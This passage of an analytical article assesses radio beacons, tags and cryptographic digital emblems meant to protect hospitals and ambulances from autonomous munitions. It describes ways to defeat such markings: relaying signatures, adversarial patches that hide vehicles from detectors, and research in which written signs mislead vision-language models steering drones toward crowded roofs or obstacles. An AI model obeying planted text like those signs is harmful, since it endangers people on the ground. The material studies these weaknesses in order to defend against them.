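and 2 kilometres in

2,000 / 50 = 40 seconds

A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would have 0.4 seconds and 8 seconds.

Only the exchange with the tag and the turn have to take place within the tag's range. The munition can complete the other steps earlier. If it detects the beacon 10 kilometres away, it has 200 seconds before impact. Its own position is already available, and a database query by satellite should take a few seconds at most if the link is working.

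The exchange itself can take a small fraction of a second, though it takes longer if several tags answer at once and the reader has to sort out their replies. Turning takes more room. An aircraft flying at speed *v* with a sideways acceleration *a* turns in a circle of radius *R* = *v*²/*a*. If it was heading straight for the tag and starts to turn at distance *d*, it passes the tag at a distance of

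√(*d*² + *R*²) − *R*

Suppose the munition can turn at twice the acceleration of gravity, which makes *R* about 127 metres. If it reads the tag at 100 metres and turns at once, it passes about 35 metres away. If the software takes one second to decide, it passes 9 metres away, close enough to hit the tagged building. With a tag readable at 2 kilometres, the munition could fly on for 30 seconds before turning and still pass almost 400 metres from the hospital.

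Two seconds is too short to refer a decision to a human, and 40 seconds is possible but tight. If the alert took 5 seconds to reach an operator who then needed 20 seconds to study the picture, the munition would be 750 metres from the hospital when the answer came. It would make more sense to ask the operator as soon as the beacon and the database match, and to use the tag only as a final check.

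Hinck and colleagues write that the exchange could take place up to 30 seconds before a missile arrives, leaving time to abort the attack or perhaps evacuate the building. They don't state the speed or range behind this figure. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover 7.5 kilometres in that time, far less than the ranges their table gives for radar. Thirty seconds is plenty of time for software to divert a missile but too little to evacuate a hospital ward.

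### What the system would cost

Neither version estimates the price, weight or power consumption of the equipment. A hospital with a generator could probably run a beacon, but an aid post in a cellar may have only batteries. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a beacon needs 100 times as much power to reach 100 kilometres as to reach 10, other things being equal.

The weapon needs a beacon receiver, a tag reader, antennas for both and a data link. This equipment would hardly burden a large drone, which can carry up to 1,360 kilograms according to Hinck and colleagues. The small drones in their survey carry at most 5 kilograms and fly for up to 45 minutes, and the grenades that such drones drop have no sensors.

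Older weapons are the hardest to adapt. Hinck and colleagues want armed forces to retrofit them and to decommission those they cannot retrofit. Both would be difficult with one of their own examples, the SMArt 155. This artillery shell searches for targets within about 150 metres and attacks without human confirmation if at least two of three features match: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier could match all three. Adding a receiver, a tag reader and a database link to the shell would amount to designing a new one, and an army short of ammunition is unlikely to scrap its stock.

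A beacon protects a hospital only from weapons that can receive its signal. If a quarter of an army's munitions had receivers, *s* in the four-step chain could not exceed 0.25 for that army's attacks, however good the beacon was. The army that pays for the receivers protects the other side's patients rather than its own, so each side has a reason to wait for the other. The authors propose an international agreement that governments would impose on their arms industries. They concede that it is questionable whether all manufacturers would take part and all governments would enforce the rules.

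The agreement would also have to settle the frequencies. Hinck and colleagues suggest embedding a red cross pattern in signals that armed forces already use, such as AIS, but they also want separate frequencies so that the emblem does not disturb existing systems. The first option would let some weapons and ships use receivers they already have, while the second would require new ones. The last amendment of Annex I shows how slow agreement can be even when few states object. According to the copy of *Annex I to Protocol Additional I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (1993) in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, experts proposed the changes in August 1990 and governments approved them by correspondence. Only 22 states replied, 19 in favour, and the changes still took three and a half years to enter into force.

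Hinck and colleagues recognise that the weapon may lose its link to the database, and suggest that a human could step in when a case is unclear. But whatever cuts that link, such as jamming or a hill, may well cut the link to the operator too. It would be better to load a copy of the database before launch. At 100 bytes per entry, a list of 100,000 sites would take only 10 megabytes. The copy would miss any hospital that had moved since the last update, though, and an enemy who recovered an unexploded munition might be able to read the whole list.

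Hospitals can be attacked even when the list is correct. The article says attackers hit hospitals in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021 even though the parties had received their coordinates. A database check built into the weapon could help if the coordinates never reached the people who carried out the attack, but not if the attack was deliberate.

Hinck and colleagues also suggest a marking for field hospitals that transmits nothing. Staff would arrange the tents or containers in a large cross, and a cruise missile would detect the shape with the radar altimeter it uses to follow the terrain. This needs no power or new receiver, but a simple altimeter measures only the height of the ground directly below the missile. One pass would give a single line of heights across the tents, which might not reveal a cross. A missile aimed at the hospital might also hit it before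 flying over enough of it to measure anything.

A database of fixed positions doesn't help an ambulance, which moves, and a beacon would reveal the position of an aid post that depends on radio silence. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and recommend that mobile units generally avoid long-range transmitters and use short-range tags or visible emblems instead.

A short-range tag is harder to find, but it also gives an approaching weapon less time to react. A tag can stay silent until it receives a query, but any drone with a reader can send one. A drone flying at 50 metres per second could search 36 square kilometres an hour if it could read tags within 100 metres on either side, and 720 if it could read them within 2 kilometres. The longer range would increase the warning from 2 seconds to 40, but it would also let an enemy search for medics 20 times as fast. Encryption can't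 solve this by restricting replies to friendly readers, because the tag has to reply to the enemy's weapons to be of any use.

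## Digital emblems with cryptographic signatures

The ICRC's digital emblem is meant to protect computers and networks from cyber operations, not vehicles from missiles. The harms it addresses include deleted patient records, tampering with medical equipment and break-ins to aid organisations' computer systems. In 2022, a cyberattack hit ICRC servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

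The project is still relevant to ambulances. A radio beacon can identify a vehicle as medical, but any other transmitter on the same frequency can send the same signal. The ICRC and its partners have spent years working out how a hostile machine could check that such a signal is genuine, which is the problem behind *t* in the four-step chain. Some of their methods would work on a munition, while others depend on the internet.

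### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature is a number attached to a message. It shows who approved the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two mathematically related keys, a private key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes

*σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

and sends *m* and *σ* together. The recipient's software computes

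Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*)

which gives "valid" only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes "ambulance 12" to "ambulance 13", the answer becomes "invalid". A signature does not hide the message, and a protective marking shouldn't be secret anyway, because the enemy has to read it.

The recipient also has to know whose public key it is using, since a forger can easily make a new pair of keys and call them the hospital's. To guard against this, an organisation that the recipient trusts signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular hospital. That organisation may hold a certificate from another one, and so on up a chain that ends with a key the recipient already has. Web browsers check websites this way, using a built-in list of trusted authorities.

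If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate by signing a statement that withdraws it. Hinck and colleagues consider revocation essential for a protective emblem because it would let an authority cancel a misused emblem, or even every emblem of a side that cheats. Cancelling all of them would be hard to defend, since honest hospitals on that side would keep their legal protection but lose the means of showing it.

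A valid signature does not make a statement true. A health ministry could sign a message declaring an ammunition truck to be an ambulance, and the message would pass every check. But the ministry would find it hard to deny later that it had signed the message, whereas it is often impossible to prove who painted a cross on a truck.

### ADEM on a hospital server

The ICRC began working with research institutions in 2020. After nearly four years of consultations, it chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Felix Linker, David Basin and others developed it at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Afnic, the registry for French domain names, describes two alternatives, which are to reserve an ending for web names, such as ".redcross", or to reserve blocks of internet addresses. With ADEM, a hospital can keep its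 existing names and addresses and attach signed statements to them.

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) defines two kinds of statement. An emblem declares that a particular server or network is protected. An endorsement declares that a particular public key belongs to an organisation and that this organisation may issue emblems.

Suppose a hospital wants to mark the server that holds its patient records. It first makes a pair of keys and puts a fingerprint of the public key into its website's certificate. These certificates go into public logs that nobody can edit undetected, so the hospital can't deny that it used the key or show different keys to different people. The health ministry, acting as the authority, then signs an endorsement, which can restrict the hospital to certain names or addresses and limit how long each emblem is valid. Other authorities, such as an aid organisation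 or a foreign government, can endorse the same hospital.

The hospital signs its own emblem. The emblem contains the server's name or address, the issuer, and the dates its validity starts and ends, about 31 days apart in Linker's example. It can also mark the use as "protective" or "indicative", a difference that painted crosses show only by their size and position.

Next, the hospital publishes the emblem in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. The server can also send the emblem directly to visitors. *Serving an Authenticated Digital EMblem over UDP* (Linker, Jackson and Basin, 2024) describes how to send it using UDP, one of the internet's basic methods for sending data.

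A military hacker who has found the server can now look up its name in the DNS. Patients, suppliers and search engines do the same all day, usually through a shared directory server, so the hospital should see nothing unusual. The hacker's computer then checks every signature, the dates, the limits in the endorsement, and whether any of the signing keys is on its trusted list. Linker recommends checking for revoked certificates against lists that browser makers distribute in advance, so the hacker doesn't need to ask anyone about this particular hospital just before an attack.

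The software grades an emblem instead of returning yes or no. The highest grade is for an emblem endorsed by an authority whose key the attacker already trusts. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem whose only evidence is a signature from an unknown key. As the specification is worded, though, even an unsigned emblem marks a server as protected. This fits the law, under which protection does not depend on the quality of the sign, but an attacker will probably give an unsigned emblem little weight.

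Linker offers no firm rule for choosing trusted keys, but suggests that military units could use those of their own state or its allies. This doesn't help in the most important case, where the hospital belongs to the enemy and the enemy's health ministry has endorsed it. The attacker could trust that ministry, which could then mark whatever it liked. Or the attacker could require a second endorsement from a neutral body, which would have to know what the marked server was really doing. For ambulances, that body would have to track thousands of vehicles during a war.

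### Proofs from the device itself

ADEM ties the emblem to a name or an address, and the people who run a network can reassign both. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a dishonest administrator can exploit this. The administrator can give the hospital server's address to a military computer, or route the military computer's traffic through the hospital's machine. In both cases every signature is genuine, but the emblem protects the wrong computer. Basin, one of ADEM's designers, is also a co-author of this paper.

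The paper proposes that the device produce a new proof for every connection. A neutral organisation such as the ICRC would install its software in a sealed part of the device's processor, which the device's owner cannot read or alter. Whenever a program on the device opens an encrypted web connection, the sealed part would add a signed token that depends on a fingerprint of that program's memory.

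To check a token, the attacker must already have broken into the device and left a small program there that connects to a server the attacker controls. The attacker knows what fingerprint this program should have, so a matching token means that the program and the sealed chip are in the same machine. The cryptography lets the attacker test this one guess without learning anything else about the device. Every connection carries a token, so the owner cannot tell whether anyone has checked one.

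Liskij and colleagues built a prototype in which producing a token added about 144 milliseconds to each connection. They used a protocol-checking program to prove that an administrator cannot move the token to another device, assuming that nobody can extract the key from the sealed part of the processor. They acknowledge that researchers have successfully attacked such chips, and anyone who obtained the key could clone the emblem. A failed check also does not prove that a device is unprotected, because somebody may have tampered with its token.

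The method also requires an attacker to hack a hospital's computer before finding out whether it is protected. Liskij and colleagues point out that the ICRC described a similar case, in which malware spreads and then detects emblems on some of the systems it has reached. But D’Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL’s lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, write that the duty to respect and protect medical units prohibits interfering with their work as well as attacking them. Even a break-in that causes no damage is hard to reconcile with that duty.

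The method doesn't work for a munition, which can't plant a program in an ambulance. The underlying problem remains, because a signed message about ambulance 12 doesn't prove that the transmitter is inside that ambulance. An enemy could replay a recording of the message or relay it from somewhere else. A munition does at least have a camera and position data, so it can compare the message with what the camera shows.

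### Whiteflag

Whiteflag is a set of standard messages that armies, aid organisations and civilians can use to exchange information in a conflict, for example about protected sites and emergencies. Devitt and colleagues, who include one of Whiteflag's developers, propose publishing the messages on a blockchain, a database that many computers copy and check. Users can add entries but can't change old ones, and each entry carries the signature of the account that posted it.

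The proposal addresses the risk that armies won't check lists of protected sites when they are short of time. Devitt and colleagues observe that the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, which was on such a list, and most of the Saudi-led coalition's strikes on hospitals in Yemen happened in fast-moving operations with little time for the usual planning. Software could check a shared record in seconds. Anyone with a full copy of the blockchain could also search it without revealing which site they were looking up.

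Hinck and colleagues reject using blockchains for protective emblems, arguing that blockchains are difficult to build and maintain and don't settle the political question of who may issue and cancel emblems. Enemies would still have to agree on the rules and then express them in software. Hinck and colleagues would prefer one neutral authority, and say the ICRC already has this role for the painted emblem.

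This misdescribes how the painted emblem works. States and other competent authorities decide who may use it, and D'Cunha and Vignati insist that no international body should control or authorise individual digital emblems either. The criticism of blockchains is sound, but it doesn't justify a central authority. With ADEM, the ICRC could be one of several endorsers, with no veto over the others.

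A blockchain's permanence also endangers mobile units. A field hospital that moves can post a correction but can't erase the old entry. After a few months, an enemy could learn from the record where the hospital had been, how often it moved and perhaps which brigade it was following.

### What the standards engineers require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working group on digital emblems began work in July 2025. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 draft of the group's requirements, covers many kinds of emblem. Five of the requirements matter most for emblems that show protection in war. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to an ambulance, an example that is not in the draft.

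| Requirement | Reason | Equivalent for an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Attackers will respect emblems only if they are confident that targets can't fake them | The message must come from a recognised issuer and refer to this vehicle |
| Undetectable validation | A target could otherwise treat every check as a warning of attack, so attackers would avoid checking | The weapon should not have to transmit anything |
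| Removal | An emblem can increase the risk of attack, so its bearer must be able to take it down | The crew can switch the signal off or cover the code |
| Decentralised authorisation | The law leaves authorisation to states and other competent authorities | Each side authorises its own medical vehicles |
| Recovery from stolen keys | A thief could otherwise go on issuing valid emblems | The weapon needs recent revocation data, or the credentials must expire quickly |

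Validating an emblem without being detected is much harder by radio than on the internet, where an attacker can hide among ordinary visitors. If the ambulance broadcasts its emblem, the weapon can receive it without transmitting, but the ambulance gives away its position. If the ambulance waits for a query, the weapon has to transmit first, and a nearby tank crew could pick up the query too. Medics will therefore prefer to wait for a query, but an army that cares about surprise will want the ambulance to broadcast.

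In July, Fainchtein and colleagues made the removal requirement stricter. An emblem now counts as removed only if nobody can tell that it was ever there, so letting it expire isn't enough. An entry on a public blockchain fails this test. ADEM does better because its public logs record an organisation's main keys, not its individual emblems, but an outsider might still be able to tell from the logs that a hospital had prepared to use ADEM. A radio emblem could fail if someone recorded the broadcast.

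The July revision also warns that displaying an emblem may make an attack more likely. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, thinks visibility can improve protection. He told Swissinfo that some people might have feared in 1864 that marked military ambulances would attract more attacks, but that the opposite proved true. The article gives no figures for this. A removable emblem lets each hospital decide whether to display it.

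Investigators may also want evidence that an emblem was present during an attack. The draft distinguishes three levels of proof: that the emblem was available at the time, that the attacker obtained it, and that the attacker checked it. If the victim could prove either of the last two, attackers could no longer check emblems undetected. With undetectable validation, a hospital could prove that its emblem was on display, but not that the attacker had seen it. A munition could record what it checked, but the explosion would normally destroy the record unless the munition had transmitted it first.

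### Domain names and physical things

Fainchtein and colleagues define an asset as a physical or digital resource, with examples that include places and things as well as servers, so an ambulance would qualify. However, their section on protective emblems in war describes only digital services. The current charter of the IETF group, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, is narrower still. The first standard will use the DNS to find emblems, and each emblem must identify its bearer by a full domain name. The charter excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and near-field communication (NFC, the short-range radio in bank cards).

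An army could give every ambulance a domain name, but a munition that detects an ambulance on a road could not get the name unless the vehicle transmitted it or displayed it in a code. The munition would then need an internet connection to look the name up. The draft mentions a simpler option for later work, in which the emblem's location identifies the asset. An NFC chip, for example, would mark the object it was attached to.

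Other parts of the draft are more useful for weapons. The general design must not assume internet access, and it should add as little as possible to the size of an emblem. One possible use is for civil aircraft, whose emblem would carry the flight plan, current position and tail number. A format that could carry this data for an airliner could probably carry similar data for an ambulance.

### From resolution to prototype

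Governments have so far encouraged the project without adopting an emblem. On 31 October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together 196 states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, adopted a resolution by consensus encouraging the ICRC to keep consulting on the development and possible use of a digital emblem. A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, pledged to promote the emblem's adoption. Fainchtein and colleagues cite a UNESCO resolution of December 2025, from a meeting of the parties to the 1954 Hague Convention, which expressed support for such an emblem. The UNESCO resolution is relevant to the blue shield, the sign for cultural property, because the Red Cross conference has no authority over that sign.

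The ICRC launched the second phase of the Digital Emblem Project on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where it presented a prototype developed with ETH Zurich. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested the prototype, according to Swissinfo. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Microsoft, the ITU, and the British and Australian Red Cross societies among the partners at the launch.

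The digital emblem is still a prototype. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* lists deployment, discovery, authentication and verification in real conditions as still needing tests, and these are most of what the emblem is supposed to do. It is also undecided who may certify an organisation as humanitarian, according to *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), a report by the Swiss regional broadcaster La Télé. Swissinfo adds that the cost is not yet known and that testing and refinement will take several years.

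The IETF working group is also behind schedule. It planned to put its requirements to a final review in November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026. It must finish them before moving on to the architecture and then the protocol. The IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* document list includes ADEM only as a related proposal, which the group has not adopted. The eventual internet standard could therefore differ from the design the ICRC chose.

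States would also have to bring the emblem into treaty law. They could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which took three and a half years the last time, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer. According to Gisel, a treaty amendment would fully apply the existing rules against misuse to the digital emblem. It would not give medical computers new protection, since the ICRC says the digital emblem only identifies protection that already exists.

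On 2 November 2026, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as an outstanding case of international cooperation online, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). The recognition may help the ICRC win support in China, but it doesn't advance the technical work.

### A munition without a network link

A munition that can't reach the internet would have to do all the checking itself. A cheap processor can verify a signature in a few milliseconds, but it is harder to load the right data into the weapon before launch and to get a short enough message to it afterwards.

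The weapon first needs a stored list of trusted public keys, including those of the enemy's medical authorities. A modern public key can be as short as 32 bytes, so one key for each of the 196 states would take only about 6 kilobytes. The two sides would have to exchange these keys before or early in a war, perhaps through the ICRC or a neutral state. If an army refused to load the enemy's keys, its weapons could recognise only its own ambulances and those that a third party had endorsed.

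The size of the message depends on how the ambulance delivers it. Hinck and colleagues consider two possible carriers for the standard type of website certificate, which takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes. They say a QR code holds 2 kilobytes, though the largest can hold almost 3, and a passive radio tag holds 1. A certificate would therefore fit in a large QR code, but only the smallest certificates would fit on the tag, leaving no room for the emblem itself. Hinck and colleagues conclude that designers may have to compress or shorten the certificate.

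A format designed for ambulances could be much shorter. The message could use 1 byte for the type of emblem, 8 for a vehicle number, 8 for a position, 8 for start and end times, and 64 for a signature, a total of 89 bytes. An endorsement might need 32 bytes for the issuer's public key, 20 for dates and limits, and 64 for the authority's signature, or 116 in all. Together they would take up 205 bytes, about a fifth of the tag. These sizes assume a common modern type of signature that a large quantum computer could break. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, an American standard meant to resist such computers, is 2,420 bytes long, too large for the tag. The largest QR code could hold one such signature, but not the two that an emblem and its endorsement need.

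A printed code has the advantage that neither the weapon nor the ambulance has to transmit, so the check is undetectable and the ambulance keeps radio silence. But the camera has to get very close. With the lowest level of error correction, a QR code needs a grid of 37 by 37 squares for the 89-byte message and about 149 by 149 for 2 kilobytes. Reading it takes at least two pixels per square. If the code is *w* metres wide with *N* squares on a side, and each pixel of the camera covers 0.00027 radians, as in the earlier example of a 640-pixel camera, the greatest reading distance is

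*d* = *w* / (2*N* × 0.00027)

The camera could read a code 2 metres wide on an ambulance roof from about 100 metres with the short message and 25 metres with the long one. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would then have two seconds left before impact with the short message, or half a second with the long one. The same camera could make out a 1.3-metre red cross from about 600 metres. The weapon could use the cross as a first warning and the code as confirmation, but only if it was ready to break off its dive at the last moment.

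If a moving ambulance's message gives its exact location, the vehicle must sign a new one as it drives, so it has to carry a private key that the enemy could capture. Headquarters can instead keep the key and sign a message in advance that covers a whole district. But a weapon would then accept that message anywhere in the district, which makes a copy more useful to an impostor.

Finally, the weapon needs a list of the keys that authorities have revoked. A list of 1,000 keys, at 8 bytes each, would be only 8 kilobytes, so its age matters more than its size. If a loitering munition receives the list at launch and flies for an hour, its copy would be at most about an hour behind the army's. An artillery shell from a depot, or a mine that lies in the ground for a year, would have a very old list or none.

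Short-lived credentials reduce the need for a list of revoked keys. If each endorsement lasts seven days, a thief can use a stolen key for seven days at most, even against a weapon that has received no notice of the theft. A 24-hour limit reduces the risk further, but crews would have to obtain new credentials every day. Evacuations in Ukraine can take up to 72 hours, so an ambulance that set out with a valid emblem could still be on the road with patients two days after the emblem expired.

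## Forging, copying and blocking machine-readable markings

A red cross is easy to forge because anyone can paint one. Machine-readable markings make some kinds of deception harder but add new ones, because an enemy can fool the software or the radio receiver as well as a human observer.

There are five ways to attack a marking. Forging means displaying one that no authority issued, such as a cross painted on an ammunition truck. Copying means recording a genuine marking and reproducing it elsewhere. Transferring means moving a genuine marking to the wrong vehicle, for instance by putting an ambulance's transmitter on a troop carrier. Fooling the detector means showing it something that isn't a marking but that the software reports as one. Blocking means hiding or jamming a real marking so that the weapon doesn't recognise it. All except blocking are forms of spoofing, which means making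 a system accept a false marking or identity.

| Attack | Painted cross | Thermal cross | Unsigned radio signal | Signed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging | Needs only paint | Needs only tape | Needs a transmitter on the right frequency | Needs a stolen key or a dishonest issuer |
| Copying | Same as forging | Same as forging | Record and resend | Works unless the message is tied to a time, a place or a challenge |
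| Transfer | Misuse a marked vehicle or move its flag | Misuse a marked vehicle or move its flag | Move the transmitter | Move the device that holds the key |
| Fooling the detector | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Little scope, since the receiver reads a code and not a picture | Only through a fault in the software |
| Blocking | Mud, covers, a pattern that confuses the detector | Water, mud, covers | Jamming | Jamming, or covering a printed code |

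An army that wants to attack ambulances has little reason to block their markings. It can switch off its own detector and, as Hinck and colleagues point out, blame a software failure. A third party that wants to provoke an atrocity has more reason to block them, but most blocking will probably be accidental.

### Patterns that fool a detector

Neural networks sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, cite the best-known case, a 3D-printed turtle made by Anish Athalye and colleagues in 2017 that a network classified as a rifle. To create a pattern that causes such a mistake, called an adversarial pattern, researchers usually take a copy of the network and use a program to adjust the pattern until the network gives the wrong answer. An enemy could get a copy from a captured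 munition, particularly if its code is unencrypted, as it reportedly was in the drones over Zaporizhzhia.

The turtle fooled a classifier, which only has to name the main object in a picture. A weapon's detector also has to find the object, often from far away, so recent tests on vehicles seen from above are more relevant. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report outdoor tests on real cars with a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. The sheet reduced the detector's confidence that it was looking at a car to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal from a height of about 40 metres, and to between 21 and 75 per cent from a drone at about 60 metres. Strips laid around the car had worked better than the roof sheet in digital tests but were less effective outdoors, perhaps because small errors in their placement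 mattered more.

These tests used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and the researchers designed the patterns with full knowledge of it. In the outdoor tests, they measured the detector's confidence, not how many cars it missed. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper, so the measurements may be several years old.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera had much less success in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026). They stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed them indoors and on a driveway, and calculated the height from which a full-size vehicle would look the same. The decal never hid the vehicle in 21 pairs of photographs equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres. As with the error-free trials of emblem detectors, this gives only an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the success rate. The researchers warn that the bound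 does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

The decal was likely to fail anyway, because the researchers scored the photographs with the detector RetinaNet. In simulations, the decal had raised the failure rate of the four detectors they tried by at most 2.6 percentage points more than a control decal of the same size. It did better in simulations against SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel, but only at low altitude. Seen from almost directly above, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Distance blurs the fine detail of an adversarial pattern, as it does the arms of a small cross.

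Scale models are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars in its "real-world" tests.

Thermal patterns have done better, though at very short range. In *AdvDyn* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at a Chinese military university, put patches of aluminium foil and insulating tape on people's upper bodies. Indoors, at 2 to 8 metres, the patches hid the wearer from a thermal detector 94 per cent of the time. Outdoors, they worked 82 per cent of the time in open country and 53 per cent in town. Patterns designed for one of those settings did better there, at 91 per cent in open country and 80 per cent in town, but the open-country pattern worked only 31 per cent of the time in town.

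The researchers then built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity they could change with a small voltage, so that one device could show either pattern. With the right pattern for the setting, it hid the wearer 82 per cent of the time in open country and 56 per cent in town. The abstract's figure of up to 91.55 per cent appears in neither table of physical results. The tests the paper calls long-distance took place at more than 15 metres, and a munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 15 metres in 0.3 seconds.

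A panel like this could also display a protective emblem, because the ICRC's thermal cross depends on the same differences in emissivity. An ambulance crew could turn the cross on when they heard a drone and off when they wanted to hide. A troop carrier's crew could do the same without leaving a painted cross on the vehicle as evidence. However, the contrast may be too weak, since the panel's cells differed by only 2 to 3 °C in the thermal image, about as much as the ICRC's tape would differ from paint under thick cloud.

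Checking a colour camera against a thermal one makes deception harder, because the pattern has to work in both images. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) designed vehicle patches that attack both cameras at once, using materials chosen for their colour and emissivity. The patches fooled combined detectors in simulation, but they would probably do worse outdoors under cloud, because the simulation ignores the heat that surfaces reflect from their surroundings.

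None of these tests involved a protective emblem. The researchers tried to hide cars and people from the software. A forger instead wants the software to detect a cross, and the simplest way to achieve that is still to paint one. An adversarial pattern would be worth the effort only if the forger wanted the software to detect a cross where people would not see one.

Among the markings that researchers have attacked in tests on commercial products, traffic signs are the most similar to protective emblems. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods for hiding signs from the recognition systems of four car models sold in the United States. Of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the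 original papers.

One likely reason is that the cars store each sign they detect until they have driven past it. A pattern meant to hide a sign must therefore work every time the car looks, while a false sign has to work only once. Suppose a munition with this kind of memory looks at a vehicle ten times, and the looks are independent. A pattern that hides a real cross in 90 per cent of looks would succeed throughout only

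0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

of the time. A pattern that produces a false cross in just 10 per cent of looks would succeed at least once

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

of the time. Memory would therefore protect ambulances from blocking but would help anyone trying to fake a cross.

### Written signs that redirect drones

Researchers have begun to let vision-language models make decisions for drones. These models can read any writing in the camera's view and sometimes treat it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to search for the wording and colours most likely to change a model's decision.

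In one test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. OpenAI's GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof when it had no sign, but did so in 73 per cent of simulated images when a sign was added. In a flight simulator, the words "Safe to land" on a debris-covered roof diverted the drone there in 92 per cent of runs. The test most like a false emblem had a drone search for a police car. The words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car led the model to accept it as the right vehicle, and signs in this task worked about 92 per cent of the time.

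All the drone tests were simulated. The researchers tested printed signs only on a small robot car, apparently indoors. When the sign told the robot to go ahead, GPT-4o produced a command to drive towards an obstacle in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent without a sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in 42 to 54 per cent of cases. One GPT-4o response mentioned that the robot might hit something, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

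Both models are now well behind the best available, but newer ones are not necessarily safer. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead in some tests because it was better at reading. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) repeated the rooftop attack on Qwen, a Chinese model, which also chose the unsafe roof because of the sign. In a separate driving test, a model without added defences ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign. A model with both faults might spare a truck labelled "field hospital" and attack a real field hospital. The researchers propose adding software that checks whether a sign is relevant to the task, which corrected the "Road Closed" error.

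Because cheap munitions can't carry such models, the danger is greater for large drones and for software that helps staff choose targets.

### A genuine signature on the wrong vehicle

A valid signature proves who issued a message, but not which vehicle is sending it. If a tank crew records an ambulance's message and rebroadcasts it, the signature is still valid because the contents have not changed.

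To tie a message more closely to a vehicle, the munition can send a fresh challenge, a random number that the ambulance must include in its signed reply. A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an old recording is useless. However, equipment on a tank can relay the challenge to a real ambulance some distance away and send back the ambulance's reply. The ambulance could instead broadcast a signed, timestamped message every second, but the equipment can relay that too.

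A position check makes relaying harder. The signed message includes the ambulance's position, and the munition compares this with the position of the vehicle in its camera's view. A tank 3 kilometres from the ambulance would fail the check. But an ambulance moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, so a munition that accepts messages up to 10 seconds old must allow for an error at least that large. A tank within 167 metres of the ambulance could then pass the check by relaying the ambulance's message. Position checks also depend on satellite navigation, which armies often jam or falsify. Including the type of vehicle in the message would help when the ambulance is a van, but not when it has the same hull as a troop carrier.

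The munition could also measure the distance to the device that answers. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the time *t* between challenge and reply gives a distance of

*d* = *c* × (*t* − *t*₀) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t*₀ is the time the device takes to answer. A relay to an ambulance 3 kilometres behind the tank adds 6 kilometres to the round trip, or 20 microseconds. The munition would then calculate that the vehicle was at least 3 kilometres further away than its camera showed. An enemy can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

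The device must answer quickly and in a predictable time. If computing a signature took a millisecond, and this time varied by 1 per cent, the measured distance could be wrong by 1.5 kilometres. Designers can avoid this error by having the two sides rapidly exchange single bits and sign a record of them afterwards. Even then, the measurement gives distance but not direction, so the munition might confuse a tank with an ambulance at the same range.

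Liskij and colleagues reject distance checks for hospital computers because they require the attacker to be physically close and the computer to cooperate openly. Neither objection is serious when a munition approaches an ambulance, because the munition does get close and the crew wants to be recognised. The remaining disadvantage is that the munition has to transmit, which may reveal it.

Revoking a stolen or misused key limits the damage only after someone has discovered the theft or misuse, and only for munitions that have received the revocation.

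None of these measures stops an army from putting a working ambulance device on a troop carrier. The device will still answer the challenge, give its true position and pass the distance check. The same is true if soldiers ride to an attack in a genuine ambulance. To detect either deception, someone has to look inside the vehicle, as the American boarding party did on the *Tachibana Maru*.

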